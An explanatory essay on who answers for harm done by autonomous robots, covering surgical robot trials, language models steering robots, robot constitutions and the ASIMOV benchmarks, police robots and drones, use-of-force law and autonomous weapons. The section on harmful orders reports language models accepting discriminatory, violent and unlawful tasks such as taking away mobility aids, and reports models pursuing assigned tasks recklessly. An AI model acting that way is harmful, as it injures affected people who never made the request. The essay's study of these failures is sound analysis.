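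On December 24, 2025, the Toumai robot clamped and cut a bile duct in a 30-kilogram pig, according to The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention*. Firstpost's *China’s AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* (2026) reports that the robot completed 88% of the steps on the first attempt and then corrected the rest. The robot's maker, Shanghai MicroPort MedBot, announced the result, which comes from a single animal.

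A study from Seoul gives much more detail and gets round a shortage of data that had held the field back. Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci, releases video of operations but not the recorded motion of the arms. Kim told Krywko that he had begged the company for the motion data, and suggested attaching motion sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments instead. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. Surgeons removing the appendix from four live rabbits produced 849 usable recordings, totalling about 135 minutes. The team trained a model on these recordings and had it operate on four other live rabbits through two general-purpose robot arms.

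The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to start each phase: approach, lift, approach with the cutting tool, cut. In three rabbits, the robot completed all four phases without the surgeon touching the instruments. This took 34, 17 and 15 seconds, including three to five seconds of cutting with electric current. In the fourth rabbit, one arm started in an awkward position, a safety limit on its joints stopped it before the model could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

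The machine made the movements in these rabbits, but the surgeon had to do the planning because the software meant to choose the phase failed. Its choice matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing among four phases would.

No learned system appears to have operated by itself on a living person. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, notes a lack of clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in human patients. Humanoid robots performed live surgery in 2026, but surgeons controlled them remotely (UC San Diego, *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery*). The SRT-H researchers thought in 2025 that human trials could come within a decade.

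### Language models that control robots

SRT-H's planner can handle one part of one operation, but a general-purpose language model could in principle plan almost any task, in a kitchen or on a hospital ward. Google tried this in 2022 with SayCan, which split a request to clean up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* recounts this history and describes what the newest models can do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can specify the exact positions that a robot's gripper should move to, and it briefly beat specialised robot models on the RoboDojo benchmark.

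In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that each model wrote and ran code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs per task and were then tested in rooms with a different layout and lighting. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. With partial credit it scored 71.0, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 57.5.

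All nine models steered the robot around packages in a warehouse without moving any. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed five dishes in the rack. They had particular trouble with grasping. Results on RoboDojo show a similar split. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that Astra did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but badly on precise handling. The strongest models built specially for robots were more precise but couldn't cope with tasks that depended on meaning.

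For now, language models work best as planners while something else moves the joints, which is also how SRT-H works. Anthropic found in July 2026 that models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot.

Speed is part of the reason. GPT-6 Astra pauses for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, whereas the model in the rabbit study needed a median of 0.02 seconds. If a robot holding a scalpel waited three seconds for instructions, the patient's breathing would move the tissue under the blade. *Robot-Use Agents* lists slow internet connections as another source of delay and warns that reliability matters most in safety-critical work. Some of the delay is easy to remove, however. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used robot arms to stand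 three bottles upright. Better control software cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4 and raised the success rate from five in ten to ten in ten, with no change to the model.

### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV tests

Engineers can't write a numerical limit for every household accident a general-purpose robot might cause, so Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has tried rules in ordinary language. A *robot constitution* is a list of these rules, given to a model along with information about the situation so that it can reject actions the rules forbid. The idea goes back to Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround", which sets out three laws. The first forbids a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm through inaction, the second requires it to obey humans, and the third requires it to protect itself. Each law gives way to those before it.

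*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) uses software to write the rules from real material, including photographs of everyday scenes and hospital injury reports, and then to amend them. In one version of the amending process, a model produces cases in which a rule would give the wrong answer and rewrites the rule to handle them. For example, "never hand anyone a knife" would stop a robot from giving a knife to a cook who asks for one, so an amended version might forbid handing over a knife blade first or to a child.

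The paper scores constitutions on ASIMOV, a set of test questions that describe situations in words and images and ask whether an action is acceptable. The score, or *alignment rate*, is the share of answers that match human judgement. The best generated constitution reached 84.3%, higher than human-written constitutions or no constitution at all, but about one answer in six was still wrong. The questions are deliberately difficult, so a robot's error rate in an ordinary kitchen should be lower, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much lower.

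Amending the rules tended to make them more general, whereas the ban on cheating that Köbis and colleagues tried worked best when it named the forbidden act. The two results are probably compatible, because that ban concerned one known act, while ASIMOV tests judgement across many situations that nobody listed. A hospital would want a specific ban on each danger it knows about and general rules for the rest.

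The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests what a robot does when it is unsure. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced it in July 2026 with its Gemini Robotics 2 models, which include the planning model that Hansen and Xu (2026) present in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. The benchmark checks whether such a model refuses unsafe commands, reports that a task is impossible or asks a human for help, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. The hand-over rule is the same as before, but the model itself has to detect when it applies. DeepMind says the new planner is its safest yet and is better at detecting when a person is close and stopping the robot until the area is clear.

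### Harmful orders and careless obedience

A robot's constitution matters most when someone gives the robot a harmful order. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) first asked language models of the time to make decisions about people described by traits such as race, religion, nationality and disability. The models gave discriminatory answers, such as labelling "mute" people untrustworthy but not "able-bodied" people. The researchers then gave the models free-text instructions, and the models accepted dangerous, violent and unlawful tasks, including taking away people's mobility aids.

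The models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how often a 2026 model would agree. The tests also recorded only what the models wrote, and no robot carried anything out. The study's lasting value is its choice of tasks. Someone who tells a robot to take away a wheelchair is the assigning party, and the person who needs the wheelchair is the affected person, who may be in the next room and know nothing about it. A safety test that measures only whether the robot satisfied its user would count the removal as a success.

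A robot can also hurt someone while carrying out a harmless order. Anthropic concluded in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) that its models had pursued assigned tasks recklessly, though the harm was to computer systems, not people's bodies. A milder, physical example comes from a separate experiment in the humanoid benchmark. Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once. The warning was clear, but they couldn't control the robot well enough to act on it.

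### Fixed limits on speed, reach and force

The rabbits in Seoul had protections that didn't depend on a model interpreting a sentence correctly. The controller capped the speed of the instrument tips at 50 millimetres a second, although the surgeons' own movements had reached 110. A tip could therefore travel at most 10 millimetres in each 0.2-second control period.

Another limit concerned the trocar, the tube through which an instrument enters the abdomen. The instrument has to pivot at that point to avoid straining the abdominal wall, so the system would abort if the shaft strayed more than 5 millimetres from the pivot. The largest deviation under the model's control was 0.84 millimetres. The deviation exceeded 5 millimetres that day only while a human was operating the arms remotely.

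Electric current could flow only if the model's signal passed a threshold, the model had output two requests for current in a row, the cutting jaws were closed, the system was armed and an operator's interlock allowed it. The jaws were closed during all the cutting that the model controlled.

None of these checks identifies what is between the jaws. If the robot had gripped a loop of bowel instead of the appendix, it could have burned through the bowel while passing every check, including the speed limit. A cap on an insulin dose has the same weakness. Force limits also have to suit the task, because a limit low enough to protect an eye would leave a nursing robot unable to lift a patient out of bed.

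A machine can also stay within physical limits by failing to do its task. Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in a simulator before operating on any live animal. One of them, GR00T-H, a general model for medical robots, strained the trocar in only 12% of trials, but it never closed the instrument's jaws on tissue. The team therefore chose the design that most often completed the whole approach without a violation.

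Still, physical limits have a large advantage over written rules. The model that interprets a constitution usually also plans the robot's actions, so a single error can make the plan unsafe and the safeguard fail. A speed cap in a separate controller holds even when the model makes such an error. DeepMind's halt when a person comes near has only part of this advantage, since stopping is a simple physical act but the model first has to detect the person.

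Physical limits and rules written in words can't replace each other. A robot can take away a wheelchair without exceeding any limit on force or speed, so only a rule about what people need would stop it. A rule against hurting people wouldn't have saved the fragile dish, but a limit on grip strength might have, if the fingers crushed it. Google DeepMind says it combines physical safety measures with AI safeguards, which seems right. Fixed limits should come first for harms that can be measured as speed, distance or force, and written rules should cover the rest.

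### Who answers for a learned movement

Suppose a hospital used the Seoul system on a person and the robot burned the bowel. If the surgeon had pressed the key for the cutting phase too early, she would bear much of the responsibility. If the phase was right and the robot drifted to the wrong tissue, she could in theory have taken back control. But the current flowed for only three to five seconds in each rabbit, and she would have to notice the error and react within part of that time. It would be unfair to treat her as if she had made the movement herself just because she was present.

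The maker has more to answer for, because it chose the recordings, the design and the tests. Yee and colleagues found that one obvious test, measuring how closely the model's predictions match the surgeons' recorded movements, is misleading. As they let training adjust more of the model's image-processing network, the average error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulator trials in which the robot strained the trocar rose from 6% to 69%. A maker that chose the version with the lowest error would have released the one most likely to injure the patient. After a published result like this, it would be hard for a maker to plead that it had relied on that test alone.

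SRT-H's planner gives its instructions in words, which would help an investigation. If the logged instruction is "place second clip on left tube" and the video shows a clip on the right one, the fault is in the model that generates movements. If the logged instruction is for the wrong tube, the fault is in the planner. Engineers would then know which model to repair, but the patient's claim would be much the same either way, since one company would probably have made both.

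The log wouldn't show why the second model turned a correct instruction into a wrong movement, and perhaps nobody could explain it. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can be blamed for an act that nobody could have foreseen. But anyone who sells a surgical robot knows that it may one day cut the wrong tissue, even if they can't foresee the particular movement. They can decide before the first operation how to test for that danger and who will pay for the injury.

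## Police robots, arrests and the use of force

Police robots act on people who, unlike surgical patients, have not consented. These robots have much less freedom to choose their methods than the newest surgical robots, and the robot in the best-known case had none.

### Dallas, July 2016

On July 7, 2016, Micah Johnson opened fire on police officers at a protest march in Dallas. He killed five officers and wounded nine others and two civilians. Officers cornered him on the second floor of a community college, about 30 feet from the SWAT team. A negotiator, Larry Gordon, talked with him for four hours, according to Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush*.

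The police chief, David Brown, asked the team for a plan that would keep other officers out of the line of fire, according to CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016). Thompson's *Standoff* (2020) describes how Jeremy Borchardt, an officer who specialised in blowing open doors and walls, went through the options. Tear gas might have driven Johnson out shooting, and many officers had no masks. Firing heavy rifles through the wall would have been guesswork, and students might still have been in the building. A robot with a shotgun would have moved slowly enough for Johnson to shoot it first.

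Borchardt suggested putting a pound of explosive on a robot because a bomb didn't need careful aim. His sergeant refused at first. The team normally used a few grams, and he feared that the blast would injure his officers or that Johnson would escape when they pulled back.

Brown approved the plan. His only limit was that officers not bring the building down, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016). Officers steered the robot by remote control to the other side of a wall from Johnson while Gordon kept him talking. Then they detonated the charge, killing Johnson.

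Brown was the assigning party and his officers were the operators. The robot chose nothing, but the officers had very wide latitude because their general orders allowed any available weapon once deadly force was justified. Borchardt compared the bomb to a rock that an officer might pick up after losing his pistol. He was right that responsibility works the same way in both cases. The people who planned, approved and carried out the killing answer for it, and the robot's maker bears almost none of the responsibility. But a bomb, unlike a rock, can injure people in the next room, and an order that permits "any weapon" doesn't address that risk.

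In Dallas County, a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, examines every police shooting. The grand jury declined to charge the officers in January 2018, CBS News reported in *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. This decision ended the criminal case but set no rule for future police use of robots. During the investigation, officials had refused journalists' requests for the negotiation transcripts, the video and the ballistic reports.

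### San Francisco writes a rule and reverses it

California requires police forces to get approval from their local elected body for certain military-style equipment, including robots. San Francisco therefore had to set a written policy in advance for a use of robots that Dallas had improvised. On November 29, 2022, its Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that allowed robots to deliver potentially lethal force as a last resort. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) explained that officers would steer the robots, which would carry explosives but no guns. Only the chief and two other senior officers could authorise such force.

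A week later, after public protest, the board voted unanimously to ban police robots from using deadly force, according to Associated Press' *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022). Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022) reported that the ban was "for now" and that the board sent the question back to a committee.

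The ban is still in the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*, which covers 17 ground robots, five of them broken. Officers may use the robots in arrests but not "as a deadly force option". In 2022 the department classed an explosive charge meant to disorient a suspect as intermediate force unless it caused serious injury or death, though it conceded that the charge could kill. An officer could therefore argue that such a charge isn't a deadly force option unless it seriously injures or kills someone. A ban on using robots to set off explosives near people would leave less room for that argument.

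The San Francisco Police Department's draft rule for drones is simpler. *Department General Order 10.12* (2026) would forbid officers to use drones "as a force option" of any kind.

In practice, San Francisco's police robots mostly carry cameras. In 2025, officers sent in small throwable robots seven times to find suspects, with no injuries, and used the other robots only in training, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

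### What police and schools use now

Police robots are autonomous mostly in how they fly. Spider's Web's *Policjant jeszcze jedzie, a dron już patrzy. To przyszłość interwencji* (2026) describes drones from the US company Skydio that wait in rooftop docking stations and can take off about 20 seconds after a dispatcher selects a call. Software helps plot the route and avoid obstacles while a human supervises from a command centre. In Redmond, Washington, callers reported three masked teenagers waving what looked like rifles. The drone's operators saw that the guns were replicas and told the officers before they arrived.

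More than 1,000 US police and public safety agencies have had federal waivers to fly drones like these, according to Truthout's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones*. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told Truthout that the drones don't have a pilot, though a person often manages the video feed.

Some drones now do part of the physical work of an arrest. In June 2026 the sheriff's office in Sacramento County, California, released video of a drone pulling a knife from the hand of a man who lay in a garage, apparently unconscious. Bindman's *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home* describes an officer in goggles flying the drone with a strong magnet attached. Deputies then went in and arrested the man, according to Police1's *From rescues to SWAT standoffs*.

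In autumn 2026 Deltona High School in Florida became the first US school to use Campus Guardian Angel, a system of drones built to use force against an attacker, made by Mithril Defense of Texas. Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* reports that the company wants its drones in the air within five seconds of an alarm and at the attacker within 15. According to Central Florida Public Media's *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (2025), a siren sounds first, then the attacker hears an order to drop the gun and lie down. If he doesn't surrender, the drones use pepper spray, and as a last resort they can ram him at 60 miles an hour.

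Humans, not AI, fly these drones, according to Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* describes a team in Austin that includes the pilots, one person who tracks the attacker, another who picks camera angles, a tactical commander who oversees the response, and four people who talk to police and staff. The company will ask local police for permission to use force but won't wait for an answer in an emergency. Nobody has yet used the system in a real shooting, and Blad (2026) calls it unproven.

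| | What the machine does by itself | What humans do |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas robot | Nothing | Choose the method, steer, detonate |
| First-responder drones | Fly to the address, avoid obstacles | Pick the call, watch the video, decide what to do |
| Sacramento drone | Nothing beyond flying as steered | Steer, take the knife, make the arrest |
| School drones | A camera may raise the alarm | Find the attacker, fly, spray, ram |

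No machine is known to have made an arrest by itself. Brandon Henderson, a defence lawyer quoted in Fernández's *Called 911?*, says a drone "cannot make an arrest, secure a scene, or put hands on a patient".

### The law of force without an officer's fear

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable seizures governs the force police use during an arrest. Most of the test for whether that force is reasonable comes from two Supreme Court decisions.

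*Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) arose after a Memphis police officer shot Edward Garner, an unarmed 15-year-old, as he climbed a fence to flee a burglary. The Court held that police may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if they need it to prevent his escape and have good reason to believe that he poses a threat of death or serious injury to them or others. They must also warn him first where feasible.

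*Graham v. Connor* (1989) set the standard for police use of force of every kind. Dethorne Graham, who had diabetes, felt his blood sugar falling and hurried into a shop for orange juice, but saw a long queue and hurried out. This made an officer suspicious. Police thought he was drunk, handcuffed him and refused him juice that a friend had brought, and he ended up with a broken foot. The Court ruled that force must be objectively reasonable. Judges consider how serious the suspected crime is, whether the suspect poses an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether he is resisting or trying to flee. They take the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, who may have had only a split second to decide.

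Using a robot changes the question of threat most. A man who points a gun at a robot instead of an officer threatens only equipment. When the robot faces him alone, police can't justify force as self-defence, only as protection for other people. Johnson could have destroyed the Dallas robot without giving police any new reason to kill him. Their reasons were the danger to the officers down the hallway and to the people he might reach if he got past them.

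Drones also weaken the case for using force on a suspect who flees. According to Truthout, a drone can follow one car across an entire city, so police who let a suspect run don't necessarily lose him. If they can arrest him an hour later in an empty street, they will find it harder to show that they needed force to stop him.

Resistance is harder for a machine to judge. A man who pulls his arm out of a metal gripper may be defying the robot, or he may be in pain or terrified. Trained officers misread Graham's low blood sugar, and software that learned from their arrests could easily repeat the mistake. Police can enter the seriousness of the crime before the robot sets off, but they may be relying on a mistaken report. The Redmond callers reported rifles that turned out to be replicas.

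The allowance for split-second decisions exists because officers are human and in danger. A robot can usually wait or back away, and the people who wrote its rules had months to think about them. Courts would have little reason to be as lenient with a robot's maker or the police force that configured it, though no US court appears to have ruled on this. In some emergencies, however, a robot's operator has no more time to decide than an officer on the scene would, such as when a school drone's pilot sees a gunman about to shoot a pupil.

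Judges can also consider what the police decided before they used force. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a rule under which some lower courts had considered only the moment of the threat, and told them to consider all the circumstances. When police use a robot, those circumstances could include what they loaded onto it and why they sent it in.

Under human-rights law, force is *necessary* only if nothing less harmful would work, and *proportionate* only if the expected harm isn't excessive for the aim. The United Nations' Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990) allow intentional killing only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. This standard is stricter than US law, which doesn't generally require police to choose the least harmful means, and much stricter than the law of war, which usually allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters without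 first trying to capture them. A robot that can wait gives police another option, which makes it harder to prove that force was necessary.

The decision in Dallas probably passes the American test, because Johnson had killed five people, was still armed and had told Gordon that the talking was over. It less clearly passes the human-rights test. The team had already put a different robot in the hallway as a sentry, and its camera let the officers move farther back, so they could perhaps have gone on waiting. But Gordon thinks Johnson might have charged them, and Johnson's bullets went straight through the plasterboard walls. On those facts the decision seems defensible, but it would be much less so if the officers could have watched from behind concrete.

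British soldiers in Gibraltar shot and killed three members of the IRA, an armed Irish group, after their superiors wrongly told them that the suspects could set off a bomb by remote control. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed this, but found by 10 votes to 9 that the state had violated the right to life through the way it planned and controlled the operation. By the same reasoning, a police force that gave a robot bad rules could be at fault even if the robot's operator was not.

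### One arrest, stage by stage

Suppose police have a warrant for a man who robbed a shop at knifepoint. They send a wheeled robot with a camera, a loudspeaker, a padded gripper and pepper gel to look for him in a car park. No police force is known to have such a robot, but the example helps separate the decisions people could make beforehand from those that depend on the situation at the time.

The police force can decide in advance what evidence the robot needs, such as a warrant and a minimum score from face-recognition software, but not whether the man by the ticket machine is the robber it is looking for. If the software wrongly matches one stranger in 10,000 and the robot scans 50,000 faces, it will stop about five innocent people while looking for one robber. The robot should therefore hand over to a human when it finds a match.

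*Giving orders.* Police can set almost everything about an order in advance, including the words, the languages, the number of repetitions and the pause between them, but not whether the person will understand it. He may be deaf or wearing headphones, or his blood sugar may be as low as Graham's was in *Graham v. Connor*. The robot risks little by waiting, so if it is unclear whether he has understood, it can repeat the order and call someone.

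The limits on a robot that restrains a suspect resemble those on the surgical robots. The police force can cap the gripper's strength, allow it to hold a wrist but never a neck, and limit how long it holds on. The cap should be safe for a frail man, even though a strong one may then break free, because letting a suspect go is usually a smaller harm than breaking his arm, and a drone can follow him.

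A list can specify which kinds of force the robot may ever use, but whether it can lawfully escalate to the next one depends on the circumstances at that moment. For example, a child may have just walked up behind the suspect. The worst design would escalate whenever a timer ran out, because a suspect doesn't become more dangerous by standing still for 30 seconds. The robot would need pepper gel so rarely that a human could approve each use.

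The exception is a suspect who attacks someone else. The robot must then either wait for a human while the attack continues or use force based on its own judgment of the scene. Mithril leaves the choice to a human pilot, who can act before the police reply. That seems better than leaving it to software, provided the pilot can see what is happening.

Police can write firm rules for when the robot must stop using force. It must release its grip when the time limit expires, even if the person seems to be resisting, because struggling to breathe can look like struggling to escape. It should never spray someone who is lying still with empty hands. Once released, the person may need a doctor, and somebody has to explain why police have detained him and take him into custody.

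### When software names the suspect

Police already use machines to help identify suspects, and mistakes at this stage have put innocent people in jail. In 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police ran a blurry still from the shop's security video through face-recognition software, which compared it with a database of photographs and produced a list of possible matches. One was an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. The report carried a warning that it was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest.

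A detective put the photograph into a set of six and showed it to a security contractor for the shop, who had watched the video but never seen the thief in person. She picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him on his front lawn, in front of his wife and daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

Her choice did not independently confirm the software's match. The software had searched a huge database for faces that resembled the one in the video. She had seen the same video, so she was likely to choose the same lookalike. Showing the photographs to three more people who had watched the video would mostly have repeated the error.

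The detective and the police department have the most to answer for in Williams's arrest. The software caused the arrest in the sense that nobody would have suspected Williams without it. But it returned a list of candidates, as its maker had designed it to, and the report came with an instruction to police not to treat a match as proof. Unlike the operator of a surgical robot when an arm slips, the detective had time to check where Williams had been that day. The police department had let its officers work as the detective did.

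Williams is Black, and in 2019 the US government's standards institute, NIST, found that many face-recognition algorithms produced far more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. A company that knew this about its own product and didn't tell the police who bought it would share the blame for the arrests that followed.

Williams sued the city, which settled in 2024 for $300,000 and changed its rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a face-recognition match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo lineup like the one in his case. This protects people better than telling officers to be careful, because it requires evidence that doesn't come from the same picture.

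A false alarm leaves much less time for checking. In October 2025 an AI camera system at a high school near Baltimore flagged a 16-year-old's empty crisp packet as a possible gun. Security staff reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal didn't know this and reported it, and armed police handcuffed the boy. In the Florida school system, a camera that detects a weapon can also launch the drones, according to DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026). A pilot would still have to decide to spray, but he would have a few seconds to see that the supposed gun was a crisp packet, and the alarm would have led him to expect an attacker.

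### More restraint, or cheaper force

Supporters of police robots argue mainly that they keep officers safer. In CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters*, Justin Marston, Mithril's chief executive, says that an officer's life is irreplaceable, while a drone is "a lump of plastic". An officer who isn't in danger can also be more patient. Lin and Ford's *I, Spy Robot* sets out a similar argument, that military robots don't attack out of fear because they have no instinct for self-preservation.

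Redmond supports this argument, since the officers knew before they arrived that they weren't facing rifles. Dallas shows its limits, because the robot there removed the risk of approaching Johnson, yet police used it to kill him. Whether a robot leads to restraint depends on what it carries and what rules police follow, which is a good reason to send robots with cameras and magnets before sending any with explosives.

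Distance might also make operators careless. Lin and Ford describe this worry about military drone pilots, but they also cite reports that pilots become more sensitive to killing because they watch their targets for hours or days and then see the bodies. That reasoning doesn't apply well to a school, where a pilot in another state might see a boy for only ten seconds before spraying him.

A more serious objection is that police who can use force cheaply and without danger may use it where they would once have talked or waited. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Marston compared his service to having a SWAT team in the car park "without the cost". A year of it costs about $20,000 for a school of 80,000 square feet. Pepper gel is much better than a bullet, but that answers the objection only when the gel replaces a bullet rather than another ten minutes of negotiation. Lin and Ford also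 note that supposedly non-lethal weapons such as Tasers have killed people.

Public records could show whether armed drones replace other kinds of force or add to them. San Francisco's police must report every year how often they use each type of equipment on the state's list. In 2025 they used flash-bang grenades 31 times and foam batons, a kind of blunt projectile, 38 times. If the city armed its drones and police used force with them, but those figures stayed the same, residents would know that the drones weren't replacing those weapons.

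Critics also fear that robots weaken accountability by spreading responsibility for one act over more people. If a school drone sprayed the wrong boy, the teacher who raised the alarm, the pilot, the commander in Austin and the sheriff could each blame somebody else. The pilots work for a private company, Mithril, so it is less clear that the Fourth Amendment binds them as it binds police. Mithril would be the obvious party to answer first, since it also makes the drones and tells the pilots when they may act without permission. The school district should answer for having accepted those terms. One participating district, Broward County, says it hasn't authorised pepper spray or any other specific capability.

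Robots have the advantage of recording what they see, which is more reliable than an officer's memory. But a recording helps an injured person only if she can obtain it. The public first saw body-camera footage from Dallas in 2021, five years after the killing, and only because somebody had filed a records request.

Few rules govern the arming of drones. *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026) argues that whether US police arm them depends more on manufacturers' principles than on law. Those principles can change, and Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, has said that the company was wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones. In November 2026 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced that it would raise its stake in Skydio from about 15% to 37% and become the only distributor of Skydio's equipment to public safety agencies in the United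 States and Canada. Axon had proposed Taser drones for schools in 2022, but paused the project as members of its ethics board resigned.

Police rules on armed drones can change quickly. In June 2026 the New Orleans police website carried a drone manual that allowed weapons with only the superintendent's written approval, whereas San Francisco's police had needed a public vote before they could arm a robot. By July 1 a new version of the manual banned weapons entirely, and the department called the earlier one a draft, according to 404 Media.

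## Autonomous weapons: the limits set before a strike

In Dallas, police officers chose the target, the method and the moment, and the robot only carried the bomb. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon still chooses the method, but leaves the exact target and the moment to the machine. Often nobody can call the weapon back, because the enemy is jamming its radio link. Any protection for people near the target therefore has to be in place before launch.

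### From activation to impact

Take a drone that hunts air-defence radars. Before launch, its operator loads a search area, a time limit and a *target profile*, which describes the target in terms that the drone's sensors can measure. For a radar, the profile might be a band of radio frequencies and the rhythm of the pulses. For a tank, it might be a shape and a pattern of heat. In the air, the drone repeats a short cycle:

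1. It searches, flying over the area while its sensor scans.
2. It compares each signal with the profile and scores the resemblance.
3. If the score passes a threshold and no abort condition applies, it dives. If the signal stops on the way down, it may break off and search again. When its time runs out, it lands, disarms or destroys itself.

The operator may not know which target the weapon will strike, or where and when, as Anews points out in an explainer. There may be three enemy radars in the area or none, and they move around. The weapon, a drone, attacks whichever one is transmitting as the drone passes. The doctor who gave the bedside pump a range order was in a similar position, since she knew the cap but not the dose at three in the morning, although she did know which patient would get it.

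The profile also leaves out the reason for the attack. Anything that emits a matching signal counts as a target, including a radar that soldiers have parked beside a clinic.

### Weapons in use, confirmed and reported

Navies have defended ships with such weapons for decades. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US and allied warships, can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. A missile skimming the waves may leave only seconds to react. The gun has little latitude because it defends one ship against fast objects heading towards it.

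Human supervision of these systems can fail. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

Israel's Harpy, on the market since the 1990s, closely resembles the radar-hunting drone above. It circles over an area and dives on a radar that matches its profile, with no further instruction.

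Drones in Ukraine mostly have more limited autonomy. Many have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach, according to Mother Jones, which lasts 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. This lets the drone keep going if jamming cuts the radio link, as often happens near the target. Where the pilot has already picked out a particular vehicle, the machine works out only how to reach it.

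There is much less evidence of machines selecting people. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones the year before, and said the drones were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that a drone had picked out a person by itself, or that anyone had died that way, and the maker said an operator had to approve each attack. Mother Jones cites a UN report that drones caused more than 80% of civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, but that figure covers drones of every kind, so it isn't evidence that machines chose the targets.

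### Three duties and five limits

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, places three duties on an attacker that matter most here:

- *Distinction*: attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians, and never soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.
- *Proportionality*: don't attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.
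- *Precaution*: take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and cancel the attack if it becomes clear that it would break either of the other rules.

These duties bind people and states, not machines. The commander therefore has to make the legal judgement before launch, and the limits on the weapon have to keep that judgement sound until impact. She can set the type of target, the area, the duration, the number of attacks and the conditions for aborting.

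Limiting a weapon to a narrow target type mainly helps with distinction, and how much it helps depends on the place. Suppose a camera drone recognises 95% of the tanks it passes and mistakes 1% of tractors and excavators for tanks. In a desert with 10 tanks and 10 tractors and excavators, it would make on average 9.5 correct matches and 0.1 false ones, so about 1% of its matches would be wrong. In farmland at harvest, with 10 tanks and 500 tractors and excavators, the same software would make on average 9.5 correct matches and 5 false ones, so about a third would be wrong. A commander therefore learns little from a maker's test result unless she knows what else is on the ground.

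An area limit lets her find that out, so it helps with all three duties. It is also one of the easiest limits for a machine to follow if the machine can determine its location, which jamming of satellite navigation can prevent.

A time limit matters because her information goes out of date. Suppose scouts have confirmed that there are no civilians within 10 kilometres of the search area, and cars on the local roads travel at 50 kilometres an hour. A family could drive into the area after 12 minutes, so if the drone searches for two hours, the scouts' check can't rule out civilians for most of that time.

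Limiting the number of attacks limits the harm a mistake can do. A cap of one attack per drone does little if the commander launches 50 drones, just as a cap on each insulin dose does little without a cap on the total. Drones with the same software also tend to make the same errors, so if one mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, the others probably will too. A low number also makes proportionality easier to judge, because a commander who authorises 20 attacks at once has to assess 20 sets of circumstances she hasn't seen.

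Abort conditions take the place of the duty to cancel a strike, but they can cover only what the weapon's sensors detect. A drone with a camera could break off its attack when a person walks up to the target. A drone that detects only radar signals could not, because it can't detect a person or a white flag.

The designer must also decide what the drone does when its radio link fails. If it aborts, an enemy can defeat it by jamming, but if it carries on, nobody can stop it when a bus pulls up near the target. Aborting seems the better default wherever civilians may be present, and an army that can't accept the loss of effectiveness has a reason to use another weapon there.

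### The same drone at sea and in a town

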